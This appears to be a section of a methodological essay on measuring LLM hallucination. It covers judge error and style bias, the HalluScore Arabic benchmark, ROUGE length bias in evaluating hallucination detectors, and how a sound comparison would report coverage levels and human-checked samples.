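All these measures need someone or something to decide what is true. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of roughly 16,000 claims. When Wei, Yang and colleagues examined 100 of the disagreements, they sided with SAFE in 76, so the human labels had many errors as well. Sun's three judges also disagreed widely, with results for the same answers ranging from a one-point gain to a 21-point loss.

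Even a judge with steady error rates distorts a comparison. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the claims are false, and the judge misses a share $m$ of the false claims and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the true ones. The hallucination rate it reports is

$$\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f.$$

If the judge misses 20% of false claims and flags 10% of true ones, a text with 5% false claims appears to have 13.5%, and a text with 20% appears to have 24%. The fourfold difference between the texts then looks less than twofold. If researchers measure $m$ and $f$ through human checks, they can solve the formula for $\pi$ to recover the true rates.

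The correction fails if the judge treats the two styles differently, which is quite likely. A search finds support for a broad claim more easily than for a precise one, even when both are true. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 10% of true claims in a detailed text but only 3% in a vague one, and misses 20% of the false claims in both. If 5% of the claims in each text are false, the measured hallucination rate is 13.5% for the detailed text and 6.9% for the vague one. Rewriting the answers more vaguely would appear to halve hallucination, even though the share of false claims is the same. People therefore need to check samples from both systems, ideally without knowing which system wrote each claim.

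A judge that checks only the main answer also misses some errors. In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) had people label 17 models' replies to 827 questions in Arabic, with a separate label for replies that answered correctly but added an invented fact. A short-answer grader would normally mark such replies as correct. Alansari and Luqman argue that, for Arabic in particular, human labels remain more reliable than automatic ones.

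HalluScore's rates don't show how often models hallucinate in everyday use, because it uses the candidate questions that were most likely to produce hallucinations when tried on language models. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but it can be unfair to the models used to choose the questions if the models they are compared with have different weaknesses.

### Length as a hallucination detector

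Evaluations of hallucination detectors, such as semantic entropy, have a similar problem. Researchers usually test how well a detector ranks wrong answers above right ones, which again requires labelling the answers. Many studies labelled them with ROUGE, which measures the overlap in words between an answer and a reference answer.

If the reference is "Olympia" and the model writes "The capital of Washington State is Olympia", the answer contains the whole reference, but only one of the answer's seven words is in the reference. The combined score is 0.25. A common threshold of 0.3 would label this correct answer a hallucination, while the bare word "Olympia" would score 1.

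ROUGE tends to mark long answers as wrong. Some detectors also give longer answers higher suspicion scores, for example by adding up $-\log p$ over all the tokens. When both biases are present, a detector that appears to find errors is partly just finding long answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Golinski, Kirchhof et al., 2025) analyses this shared bias and shows that it can change which detectors rank highest.

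*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski, Sawczyn and colleagues, 2025) found that simple rules based on answer length could rival complex hallucination detectors. It also found that ROUGE flagged many answers that people considered correct. Replacing ROUGE with a language model judge that agreed better with people lowered the measured performance of some established detectors by as much as 45.9%.

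Length may still help indicate whether an answer is false, since a model may ramble when it lacks the relevant information. But if a detector does no better than a word count, its evaluation hasn't shown that it can recognise a false statement. Every evaluation of a detector should include length as a baseline and test whether the detector still works among answers of similar length.

### What a sound comparison would report

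Suppose an ordinary model attempts 90% of a set of questions and gets 30% of its attempts wrong, while a new decoding method attempts 60% and gets 15% wrong. The new method halves the error rate on attempted questions, but it also attempts fewer of them. Now suppose the ordinary model declines whenever two of its samples disagree, and that it then also attempts 60% and gets 16% wrong. Nearly all of the apparent gain came from declining questions, which a much simpler rule does almost as well. If the ordinary model still got 25% wrong when attempting 60%, there would be a strong case that the new method does more than decline questions.

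To distinguish fewer falsehoods from a change of style, a test should report risk at three or more levels of coverage, from cautious to nearly complete. It should list correct, wrong, partial and declined answers separately at each level, so that readers can apply their own penalty for errors. A model that never declines needs a different comparison, such as accuracy on the full set.

For long answers, the equivalent is to count distinct true and false claims at several lengths. Imposing one word limit on both systems isn't enough, because Kapur and colleagues' results suggest that the limit itself may change what a model includes. Comparing answers that happen to have similar lengths is a useful second check. Dhuliawala and colleagues' test of shorter biographies is a good example to follow, since it showed that cutting text alone barely improved precision.

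Human annotators should then check a random sample from each system, including some claims that the automatic judge accepted. With 200 claims per system and an error rate around 10%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. A sample of that size is enough to confirm a fall from 20% to 10%, but confirming a fall from 10% to 8% would take several thousand claims per system.
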